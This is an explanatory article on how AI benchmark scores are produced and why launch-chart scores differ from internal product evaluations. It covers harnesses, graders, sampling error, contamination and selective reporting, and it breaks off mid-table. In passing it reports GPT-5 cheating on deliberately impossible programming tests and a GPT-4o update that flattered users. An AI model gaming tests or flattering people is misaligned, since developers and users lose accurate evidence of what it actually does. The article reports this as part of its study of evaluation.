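# Published AI Benchmark Scores and Product Evaluations: Different Purposes, Different Evidence

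## How a benchmark score is produced

An evaluation is a test that gives an AI system tasks and scores what it does. A benchmark is a fixed, named evaluation that people use to compare different models, much as a university uses an entrance exam to compare applicants from different schools. The result is usually the percentage of tasks that the system passed. When a company puts that percentage in a launch post, a chart or an advertisement, it becomes a headline score. Many headline scores for large language models, the technology behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now come from tests in which the model does a piece of work, often programming.

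### One task, from bug report to percentage

SymPy is a free Python library for doing algebra. Someone reported that one of its functions, `kernS`, crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. A programmer fixed the bug and added a test that would catch it if it came back. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the report as an example of a well-made benchmark task.

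The task comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark made of real repairs like this one. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported problem, altered the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. The `kernS` bug is also in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that programmers checked by hand. The model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the repair. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the model can't see the human fix or the tests that will decide the result.

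A language model only generates text, so it can't open a file or run a program on its own. The harness, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs it on the tasks. For the `kernS` bug, the process would be roughly as follows. The harness assembles a prompt with instructions, the bug report and a list of tools. The model responds with a request, such as a search for `kern` in the file that defines the function. The harness runs the search inside a container, an isolated computing environment with a copy of SymPy, and adds the result to the prompt. The model then sends requests to read some lines, edit them and perhaps run a small test it has written. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the time runs out. Someone had to decide which tools to offer, how much output to feed back, how to handle a malformed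 request and when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these as harness decisions.

At each turn the model can also work through the problem at length before it answers. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much computation it spends on a task. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 has five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", according to the news site The Decoder.

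The final output is a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. A grader is the code, model or person that decides whether an output passes. Here it is a script that applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human repair and passed after it; for this bug, the new test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the repair and must still pass, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something they cover will fail. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, with no partial credit. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. When Jimenez and colleagues first ran SWE-bench, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks, or about 45.

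### What the score belongs to

A benchmark's percentage score depends on the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the grader, although leaderboards often label it with only the model's name.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, measured how much the harness contributes to scores on a newer benchmark of 642 repair tasks. They ran each of three models, at its highest effort setting, in three harnesses. The figures are percentages of tasks resolved.

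| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The harness mini-swe-agent offers a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Switching harnesses changes the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by less than two points, but Inkling scores 7.5 points lower with Pi than with OpenCode.

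Estimates of the harness's effect in general vary a lot. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, it often matters more than the choice of model. They cite a leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, reports differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. But Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found gaps of only 0 to 8 points for the same model, all but the largest within the margin of error. (Cost was another matter. Some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write.)

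Part of the explanation is probably that Kimi K3 already solves nearly everything in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so no harness can add much, whereas Inkling's score had more room to rise or fall. Epoch AI likewise finds that harnesses matter most for weaker models. The model's name alone doesn't show whether the harness had no effect on the score or changed it by ten points or more.

The amount of computation a model can use also affects its score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did not change the effort setting but raised the total token allowance for each task to between ten and a thousand times the usual amount. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions across many subjects). Time limits also affect scores. Lambert reports in *The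 Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

The highest effort setting doesn't always produce the best score. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored slightly lower at "max" than at one setting below it on two benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "high" effort.

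The grader can also change the score, even when the model's work stays the same. On the older version of their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found 44 runs in which the grading script could not install its hidden tests because the model had edited a file that those tests also changed. The repaired script lost no runs that way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks a system to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found several faults, including a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After the faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

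### Sampling error

Suppose a system passes 400 of 500 tasks, for a score of 80%. Those 500 are only a sample of the tasks that the benchmark's builders might have picked, and on another 500 the same system would have scored a bit higher or lower. Sampling error is the name for that wobble. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for its typical size, the standard error, as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks:

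√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Loosely, if someone repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score the system would get on an endless supply of such tasks.

If a rival model scores 82%, or 410 passes, its lead is two points. The standard error of that lead is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, or about 2.5 points. The interval for the lead is therefore roughly −2.9 to +6.9 points, which is consistent with no difference or a modest lead for the other model.

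This interval is a little too wide, because both models were tested on the same 500 tasks and an unusually hard batch would have lowered both scores. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task. If the rival solved 35 tasks that the first model failed, and failed 25 that the first model solved, the interval narrows to about −1 to +5, which still includes zero. By the same calculation, the interval for a two-point lead excludes zero only if the models' results differ on about 26 or fewer of the 500 tasks.

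Some of the error in a score comes from the model, because language models pick their words partly at random and a system can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports, from 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, that a score from one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was counted. Repeating the runs reduces this error, but slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for the same benchmark that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain. Repetition does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Lambert's rule of thumb is that a gap of about one point between two press releases is noise, but for single runs on 500 tasks, larger gaps can also be noise.

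### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. For example, the report, repair and test for the `kernS` bug have been on a public website for years, and developers train their models on public code. Half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and Brand and Denain think it is safe to assume that current models have trained on the relevant projects, and probably on the bug reports too. A model that has memorized the repair gets the same score as one that solves the problem without having seen it.

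A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 99.1%, a difference of two tasks in 642. Dan and colleagues say that gaps this small among the leaders are not differences in capability. Their benchmark still separates weaker systems, the lowest of which scored 87.2%, so a test can be saturated for one group of models and useful for another. Product teams can also keep running a saturated test to catch regressions, since a new failure on an easy task suggests that something broke. To keep ranking the leaders, maintainers have to make the test harder, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers did by removing its saturated tasks for version 4.0.

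### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. This can happen to benchmarks in two ways that are easy to confuse.

A developer who trains towards the test changes the model by choosing training data, practice tasks and settings that raise the score. The model may well get better at programming, but it will tend to improve most at the kinds of task in the benchmark, such as fixing small, clearly described Python bugs with tests attached. Unlike contamination, this does not require leaked answers.

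Selective reporting can make a model look better without changing it. If two equally good models are tested on 50 benchmarks, sampling error alone will put each ahead on about 25. Anyone who publishes only the results that favour one model can show it winning on every reported benchmark, even though all the numbers are correct.

According to Lambert, AI companies tune their models on the roughly 50 evaluations they care about most, then publish results for a subset. That subset isn't necessarily flattering, but outsiders can't see the rest. The companies also don't disclose which of the published benchmarks they tuned on and which they held out as a clean check.

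### Who reads the scores

Buyers use scores to decide which model to pay for, and Dan and colleagues note that practitioners choose harnesses the same way. Investors and other funders use them to decide where to put their money. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that a poor result on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 contributed to a funding shortage of some 25 years, until a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, revived interest in 2012. Journalists use scores to decide whether a new model is news and which company to describe as ahead, and researchers use them to decide which methods are worth building on.

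A buyer loses most from a score that is too high, but for regulators and others deciding whether a model can do something dangerous enough to call for safeguards, a score that is too low is the worse error. OpenAI said it cleaned up SWE-bench in 2024 because it was using the benchmark to track how far its models could act on their own, and faulty tasks were making them look less capable than they were.

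## Two purposes: persuading outsiders and deciding what to ship

Buyers, investors, journalists and regulators see a model's scores from outside the company that built it. People inside the company also read test results, but they have far more information. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which maps who sees what in this market, lists a developer's internal signals as including user data, commercial metrics and the results of internal attacks on the model. An engineer with access to all of that usually wants to know whether last week's change broke something, and rarely whether the model is impressive.

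### The two purposes

A company uses a test result to persuade when it shows the result to outsiders to change what they think of a model. These outsiders decide whether to buy, invest, take a job at the company or write that it is ahead of its competitors. A launch chart succeeds if it changes some of their minds. A score that impresses nobody doesn't help, even if the measurement was careful, so the company will usually leave it off the chart.

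The people who build a system use test results to decide what to do next, such as shipping a new version, holding it back or repairing it. Take an assistant that reads sales enquiries and books product demonstrations, an example from OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025). Suppose the team tries a new version on 200 stored emails and it handles 92% of them correctly, against 90% for the old one. But 11 of the 16 failures were emails from people who wanted to cancel a demonstration, and the assistant booked them another. The company wouldn't advertise that finding, but it is probably the team's most useful result of the week, because they now know what to fix and that they shouldn't ship yet. OpenAI describes the goal of measurement as finding "concrete examples of how and when the system is failing", and recommends adding each new kind of error to the test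 so that the next evaluation checks for it.

A product evaluation can also succeed by settling a choice. If a cheaper model handles the emails as well as an expensive one, the team can switch.

In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, the computer scientist Reiter uses cheating to show how the two purposes differ. Researchers gave models programming tasks with tests that nobody could honestly pass, such as one that required a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases. No developer or company that Reiter has worked with would bypass its own tests like that, since they run the tests to deliver better software. To Reiter, AI vendors seem to treat benchmarks as marketing tools, and to have noticed that good scores raise their valuations while academics' doubts about those scores don't lower them. Reiter gives no figures for this, but the incentives do differ,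 because a team that cheats on its own product tests ships the bugs it hid.

### Research, product and risk evaluations

Many internal tests have little to do with a product. Research evaluations help a lab choose among the many variants of a model it trains, which differ in their data mix or settings. Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, notes that labs make this choice using benchmark numbers. A test used this way has to give the same model nearly the same score each time. While building its Olmo 3 models, Ai2 measured how much scores varied between identical runs. The standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.25 points on MATH, a set of competition problems.

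Suppose one training run produces a model that is truly one point better than another. The noise in the difference between two scores is √2 times the noise in one score, or about 2.1 points on GPQA, so a single test of each model would put the worse one ahead about a third of the time. With the noise level of MATH, that would happen about once in 400 comparisons. Averaging repeated runs also reduces noise. Ai2 averaged ten runs of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, which turned it from one of the noisier benchmarks into one of the steadiest. A test can be useful for these comparisons even if it resembles nothing that users do and its score means nothing outside the lab. Lambert writes in his textbook, the RLHF Book, that labs often keep such tests private, including the data OpenAI used to predict how GPT-4's training would turn out.

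A product evaluation measures how well one product does its users' tasks, so it tests the prompts, tools and interface as well as the model. OpenAI distinguishes "frontier evals", which its researchers use to compare models, from "contextual evals", which are each built for a specific product or internal workflow. Its teams have built dozens of contextual evals. A model that scores highest on every research test can still fail at a product's task, for example by booking a demonstration for a customer who wants to cancel.

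Risk evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, or whether the safeguards against it hold. They help developers decide whether to release a model, and developers publish results from them to convince governments and the public that the release is acceptable. A company that wants to ship therefore hopes for a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, whereas it hopes for a high score on a programming test.

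Good programming scores can't replace this kind of evidence. One developer had promised to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with each new deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked it down because the cards would cover only "performance on public benchmarks". The reviewers wanted the company to publish all its assessments of risks and safeguards.

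### Lambert's argument

The best-known case against launch scores dates from December 2023. Google had just announced its Gemini models with a chart that put the largest above GPT-4, and the following week Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, answered with a chart that put GPT-4 back on top. Lambert responded in his newsletter, Interconnects, with *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

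1. The company that publishes a comparison picks the benchmark and the conditions, including the prompting technique, and can pick ones that suit its own model.
2. Outsiders cannot repeat the run. Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model, so it could not know what Ultra would have scored with Microsoft's prompts.
3. Without access to both models nobody can make a fair comparison, and without a fair comparison the numbers are "marketing, not science".

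Lambert said that companies also hide their training data, so outsiders can say little about why two scores differ. Google also had a reason to make its own results look good, since looking better than OpenAI might raise its share price.

Lambert concedes, oddly, that the affair left him trusting OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores *more*, because people who simply want to build the best possible models still hold a lot of power there. That may well have been true, but it is a judgement of character. Outsiders could not see those companies' training data or test settings either, so the argument against Google, if it holds, applies to them too.

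A few months later, Interconnects' *Evaluations* made a milder claim, that evals had become "as much a marketing piece as a measure". Then, in Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand*, Lambert wrote that the original post had missed the deeper reasons for distrust. He gave a less cynical explanation, that labs adjust their tests to suit their own needs, above all to tell one training run from another. They may write special prompts for a benchmark or change which problems it contains. At launch they publish the score without all the inputs that produced it. Those inputs differ from lab to lab, and small changes to them can move the result, so two companies that both report 80% on a benchmark may have run different tests. "There are good intentions underpinning the marketing," Lambert wrote, and the 2026 text of the RLHF Book repeats the account almost word for word.

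This argument is better than the original because it doesn't assume anyone was dishonest, and it explains how a number that was good enough for the people who produced it can mislead everyone else.

### How well the premises hold

Someone has to pick the test conditions, and the comparison is fair if the publisher puts every model through the same ones. The French company Mistral did this for its Mistral 7B model, rerunning all the rivals in its own pipeline. But this is unusual. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (those that anyone can download), found that the publishers of 8 reports reran the rivals under one setup, while the publishers of 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, because a company can't always run a rival's model, but it leaves the reader unable to tell how much of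 a gap in scores comes from the models and how much from the testing.

A motive to persuade doesn't make a number false. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of inflation by using a statistical method to estimate each model's ability twice on a single scale, once from benchmarks on which at least one of eight big labs had published a score and once from benchmarks that none of the eight had reported. Models looked stronger on the benchmarks the labs had reported, as they would if labs inflated their scores. The gap was 0.12 units, which is two or three months of progress at the rate the paper measured, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large (the average p-value was 0.22).

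I would not read this as an acquittal, and neither should anyone choosing a model.

Google DeepMind paid for the work and employed two of the five authors. The comparison covered only 19 benchmarks, too few to rule out a modest effect, and it counted a benchmark as advertised for every lab if any one lab had reported it. The result makes gross inflation across the whole industry look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out individual cases. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Meta's Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team did not run the same model on every benchmark. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim takes a middle position, arguing that developers who aim at known tests make models very difficult to compare but don't make the tests meaningless.

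The premise about access is now the most outdated. It was true of Gemini Ultra, but on the day of Lambert's post Google made the smaller Gemini Pro available through an API, a service that lets other people's software send prompts to a model. Outsiders now test many models this way within days of release. The Korean journalist 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra right after its release in September 2026. OpenAI's president was calling the model a generational leap, but it scored 61 points on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as its predecessor, and tied for fifth place. Critics blamed the index, perhaps rightly, but OpenAI clearly had no control over the score.

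Running the model is not the same as repeating the company's test, though. A reader made this point in the comments under the 2023 post, suggesting that the real divide was between open and closed testing methods, not open and closed models. The evidence since then favours that reader. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. Usually the missing item was the limit on output length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings and the outsiders' entries gave about 17% of them. (Some settings may sit in documents that nobody has copied into the databases.)

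Checks by a second party were also rare, with only one party reporting a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Of the 181 cases where Reuel and colleagues could compare different organizations' figures for the same metric, 94 differed by more than the project's 5% threshold, which does not account for sampling error. Launch posts have not improved much. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes a week in September when published scores suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for programming, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, although there was very little information about how anyone had obtained those scores.

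So outsiders can often test a model themselves, but they can seldom check how the developer measured its launch score. If the model is on sale, calling that score "marketing, not science" is too strong, because an independent tester can run the model and its rivals on the same test. The launch score remains unverified until someone does this.

Labs use both public and private tests to guide development, though Lambert's argument could also leave the impression that they use public ones only to advertise. According to the RLHF Book, the public tests that labs have focused on in training include the general-knowledge test MMLU and later GPQA. When OpenAI mentions the frontier evals that its own researchers rely on, it invites readers in a footnote to contribute to GDPval, its public benchmark of professional work. This is somewhat reassuring for outsiders, since a company that bases expensive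 decisions on a test has a reason to keep it accurate. But months of training towards the test will also have raised the score.

### Hard cases

Sometimes a company publishes a new benchmark together with the model that scores highest on it. This may be innocent. A company that builds a model for a new kind of work may find that no test of that work exists, write one, and improve the model until it passes. It could also have chosen the tasks after seeing where its model was strong. The two cases look the same to outsiders, who see only a new benchmark with the company's model in first place. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues from an economic model that firms have an incentive to steer benchmarks towards their own strengths, and that the incentive grows with the stakes.

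The history of FrontierMath is more informative than the ranking of models on it. OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024 with a score on this benchmark. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI had paid to have the benchmark created, OpenAI and the benchmark's developer had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until the launch, and only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on it. Mathematicians and journalists therefore judged the benchmark without knowing who had funded it, though this doesn't show that OpenAI broke the verbal agreement.

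The mental-health company Spring Health took a different approach with *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. The company published the code, took public comments for 60 days and reported results for the flagship models of four AI companies. Spring Health still has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone who suspects the test is biased can run it to check.

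Publishing a poor result is some evidence of a company's honesty, but the company may still be trying to persuade outsiders. In May 2025 OpenAI explained how it had released an update to GPT-4o that was extremely flattering to users. According to the RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, the update did well in offline tests, and users in A/B tests preferred it. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery. The account is useful to anyone who builds such products, but it was also addressed to a public that had already seen the problem, and candour may be a company's most persuasive response in that position. Anthropic's account of scoring 42% on CORE-Bench likewise included the corrected score of 95%.

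The most common hard case is a single score that serves both purposes. The score can be decent evidence for a lab's release decision but poor evidence for the claim in its advertisement. Suppose a lab tests two candidate models on SWE-bench Verified in its own harness. One scores 78% and the other 80%, and partly for that reason the lab releases the second. The launch post then compares the 80% with a rival's published 79%. Both candidates ran in the same harness with the same prompts and time limits, so any quirk in the setup affected both and mostly cancelled out. The rival's score came from a different setup, so such quirks don't cancel out in the launch post's comparison. Choosing the higher of two noisy scores also makes the published figure a little too high on average.

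A test used for one purpose can later serve the other. CursorBench began as an internal test at the coding-tool company Cursor, which later published scores from it. A benchmark that a vendor used to advertise can also help a customer choose a model. Hugging Face's *What is model evaluation about?* suggests that people looking for a model try the top few from a leaderboard, and perhaps rerun existing benchmarks themselves for more detail.

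A test's purpose therefore depends on how it is used in each case, so calling SWE-bench or GPQA a "marketing benchmark" doesn't establish what any given score was used for. A test's design still limits which uses it can serve well. *More than Marketing?* (2024), which draws on interviews with practitioners, concludes that most benchmarks offer limited help with deployment decisions, because the difference between a score of 70 and a score of 80 is meaningful only if the benchmark was built to inform the use in question. The team with the email assistant could run SWE-bench purely for its own information and still not learn what happens when a customer tries to cancel.

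## How testing choices raise a published score

A company can often get a higher score from a finished model without retraining it or misreporting anything. Someone has to choose the prompt wording, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort, the harness and the rival's score used for comparison. Each choice can make a difference of several points, and the people choosing usually know which result the company would prefer.

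### Prompts and worked examples

MMLU is a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics, and nearly every launch post in 2023 quoted a score on it. Testers usually ran it "5-shot", which means they put five sample questions with answers before each new question, and the model then picked an answer immediately. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its score as 86.4%, compared with 75.2% for the best earlier system.

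That December, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, and its *Introducing Gemini* called it the first model to outperform human experts on the benchmark. Google's launch page put the 90.0% beside GPT-4's 86.4%, with a footnote saying that the two evaluations used different prompting techniques.

Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning and an answer 32 times for each question, a method Google labelled CoT@32 (for "chain of thought"). If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the most common one counted. Otherwise, the software discarded all 32 and used the answer the model gave without any reasoning. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes this method and includes the like-for-like comparisons that the launch page left out. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

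| How the models took the test | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 5-shot | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Both CoT@32 | 90.04 | 87.29 | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 |
| Launch page: Gemini Ultra CoT@32, GPT-4 5-shot | 90.0 | 86.4 | Gemini Ultra by 3.6 |

With 16,000 questions, the standard error of a score is only about a quarter of a point, so chance doesn't explain the gaps between GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. GPT-4 did better with the simpler method and Gemini Ultra with the elaborate one, which added more than six points to Gemini Ultra's score and less than one to GPT-4's.

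Google could defend listing GPT-4 at 86.4% on the launch page because that was OpenAI's own figure, but Google's staff had measured 87.29% through OpenAI's API the month before. The claim that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts was weaker than the claim that it outperformed GPT-4. The benchmark paper estimates expert performance at 89.8%. Gemini Ultra's published score was about one standard error higher, and its score with the usual 5-shot prompt was six points lower.

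Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*, published on 12 December, reported GPT-4's scores with Medprompt, a prompting method developed for medical questions that combines the results of several calls to the model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. Microsoft then extended the method into Medprompt+, which also asks each question with a simpler prompt and uses GPT-4's confidence in the candidate answers to choose the final one. With Medprompt+, GPT-4 scored 90.10%, which was 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra, or about ten questions in 16,000.

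GPT-4 therefore had at least three accurate MMLU scores in December 2023: 86.4%, 87.29% and 90.10%. A customer who typed a question into ChatGPT got one answer to one prompt, so the lowest score is the best guide to how accurate that answer was likely to be. The highest is somewhat useful to an engineer willing to pay for dozens of calls per question, although Microsoft noted that Medprompt+ needed confidence scores that the public API did not yet supply.

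### Number of attempts

Gemini's 32 attempts ended in a vote, which needs no answer key. A user who can afford the extra computation can hold the same vote and get the same benefit. Google used a plain majority vote of 32 for GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, where Gemini Ultra scored 94.4% against 92.0% for GPT-4. OpenAI had obtained the 92.0% with a 5-shot prompt and step-by-step reasoning. (It had also put some of the benchmark's practice problems into GPT-4's training data, and its report says so.)

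A measure called pass@k is more generous than a vote, because it counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Anthropic contrasts it with pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Take a system that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, each independent of the others:

pass@3 = 1 − (1 − 0.75)³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

A company could accurately report this system's score as 98% (at least one of three attempts succeeds), 75% (a single attempt succeeds) or 42% (all three succeed). The 98% is fair if there is a way to identify the successful attempt, as when a programmer runs three patches against a test suite and keeps the one that works. A customer who asks a support assistant for a refund gets only one attempt, and a company with thousands of such customers should care about the 42%, because it wants the assistant to get every case right.

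### Reasoning effort

Clever prompts matter less than they did in 2023. *From Medprompt to o1*, a later Microsoft study, found that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model built to reason at length before answering, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt, even without special prompting. Worked examples made o1-preview perform worse. Models now do internally much of what Google and Microsoft had to build by hand, and testers control it through the reasoning-effort setting.

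Snorkel AI's current *Software Engineering* leaderboard, for example, scores models on 196 checkpoints across 36 programming problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 31.6% of the checkpoints at "XHigh" effort, for $3.87 each, and 29.1% at "Medium", for $1.33 each. (The two runs used different versions of the harness, so effort may not explain the whole difference.) Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.6% at "Medium", for $0.99 each. If a chart shows GPT-6 Astra's best run, it leads Opus 5.5 by four checkpoints, but it trails by one if both models are shown at "Medium". Sampling error could easily produce either gap, but a bar chart without error bars wouldn't show that, or that GPT-6 Astra's extra 2.5 points came with nearly triple the cost.

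Labels like "Medium" also mean different things at different companies, so even the second chart isn't an exact comparison. Comparing cost per task is more useful, since buyers pay in dollars.

### Harness and grader

Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, shows how much a harness and a grader can affect a score. The benchmark's maintainers, who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton, put every model through their own standard harness, CORE-Agent, so that buyers could compare models on equal terms. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told them that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the maintainers confirmed this over three days. Changing the harness raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to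 95%.

The grading faults came from reasonable decisions. The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range contained only that number, and the script marked answers wrong if they differed by a rounding error. Some tasks were also ambiguous, and one had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. Nobody noticed while the best systems scored around 20%, because they rarely got far enough to trigger the faults.

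The harness had very different effects on different models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 has the highest score of the four models in CORE-Agent and the lowest in Claude Code. Its nine-point drop may be noise, since the percentages imply a test of only 45 tasks, and nine points is four tasks. The 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is far too large to be noise. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)* page lists the same 42% for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent at high effort, so more reasoning didn't raise its score. That run cost $153, while the run in Claude Code cost $87, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page.

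The maintainers aren't sure why this happened. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Either explanation makes a fair comparison difficult, because a single standard harness can handicap some models, and if each company uses its own harness, the score measures the company's engineering along with the model. The Claude Code figure is more useful to customers who will use Claude Code, but those who plan to build the model into their own software can't count on getting the same result.

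The maintainers arrived at the 95% by correcting the grades on Opus 4.5's answers by hand, so it would be unfair to compare that figure with another model's uncorrected score. The faults came to light because an employee of the model's developer looked for reasons the score was low. Developers have much less reason to look for faults that make their scores too high.

### Old figures for rivals

In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus with a table that showed it ahead of GPT-4 on MMLU (86.8% to 86.4%), on the mathematics test MATH (60.1% to 52.9%) and on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs (84.9% to 67%). According to Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the GPT-4 figures came from OpenAI's launch a year earlier. By March 2024, OpenAI was selling a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo.

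In its reply to Google, Microsoft had reported higher scores for GPT-4 Turbo, with 87.8% on HumanEval and 68.4% on MATH. Against those scores, Claude 3 Opus goes from leading by 18 points to trailing by three on HumanEval, and from leading by seven to trailing by eight on MATH. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that Microsoft's engineers had reported higher scores and attributed them to optimized prompts, but Chan read Microsoft's code and found that Microsoft had run GPT-4 Turbo without special prompting on these tests. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks that both models had been tested on.

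Chan doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and there is a good case for leniency. OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores, so a competitor that wanted official figures had to use old ones. Chan had also used all of these models and thought Claude 3 Opus was slightly better than any version of GPT-4 then available. The table exaggerated Opus's lead, but Opus may still have been the better model.

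Two months later, OpenAI made roughly the same kind of uneven comparison with its rivals that Google had made with OpenAI. Its launch post for GPT-4o compared an MMLU score of 88.7%, obtained with step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), with rivals' scores obtained without it. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI stated in the caption that GPT-4o had used chain of thought, but a reader could easily miss that the other models hadn't. When Anthropic published its next model in June, the *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* quoted the 88.7% in a footnote that named the prompting method, so readers could at least allow for the difference.

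### Epoch AI's check of GPQA scores

As far as anyone has shown, the individual scores in all of these disputes were accurate. Epoch AI tested whether published scores are generally accurate, using GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model that had both a published score and an Epoch AI score, and compared the two.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
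|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
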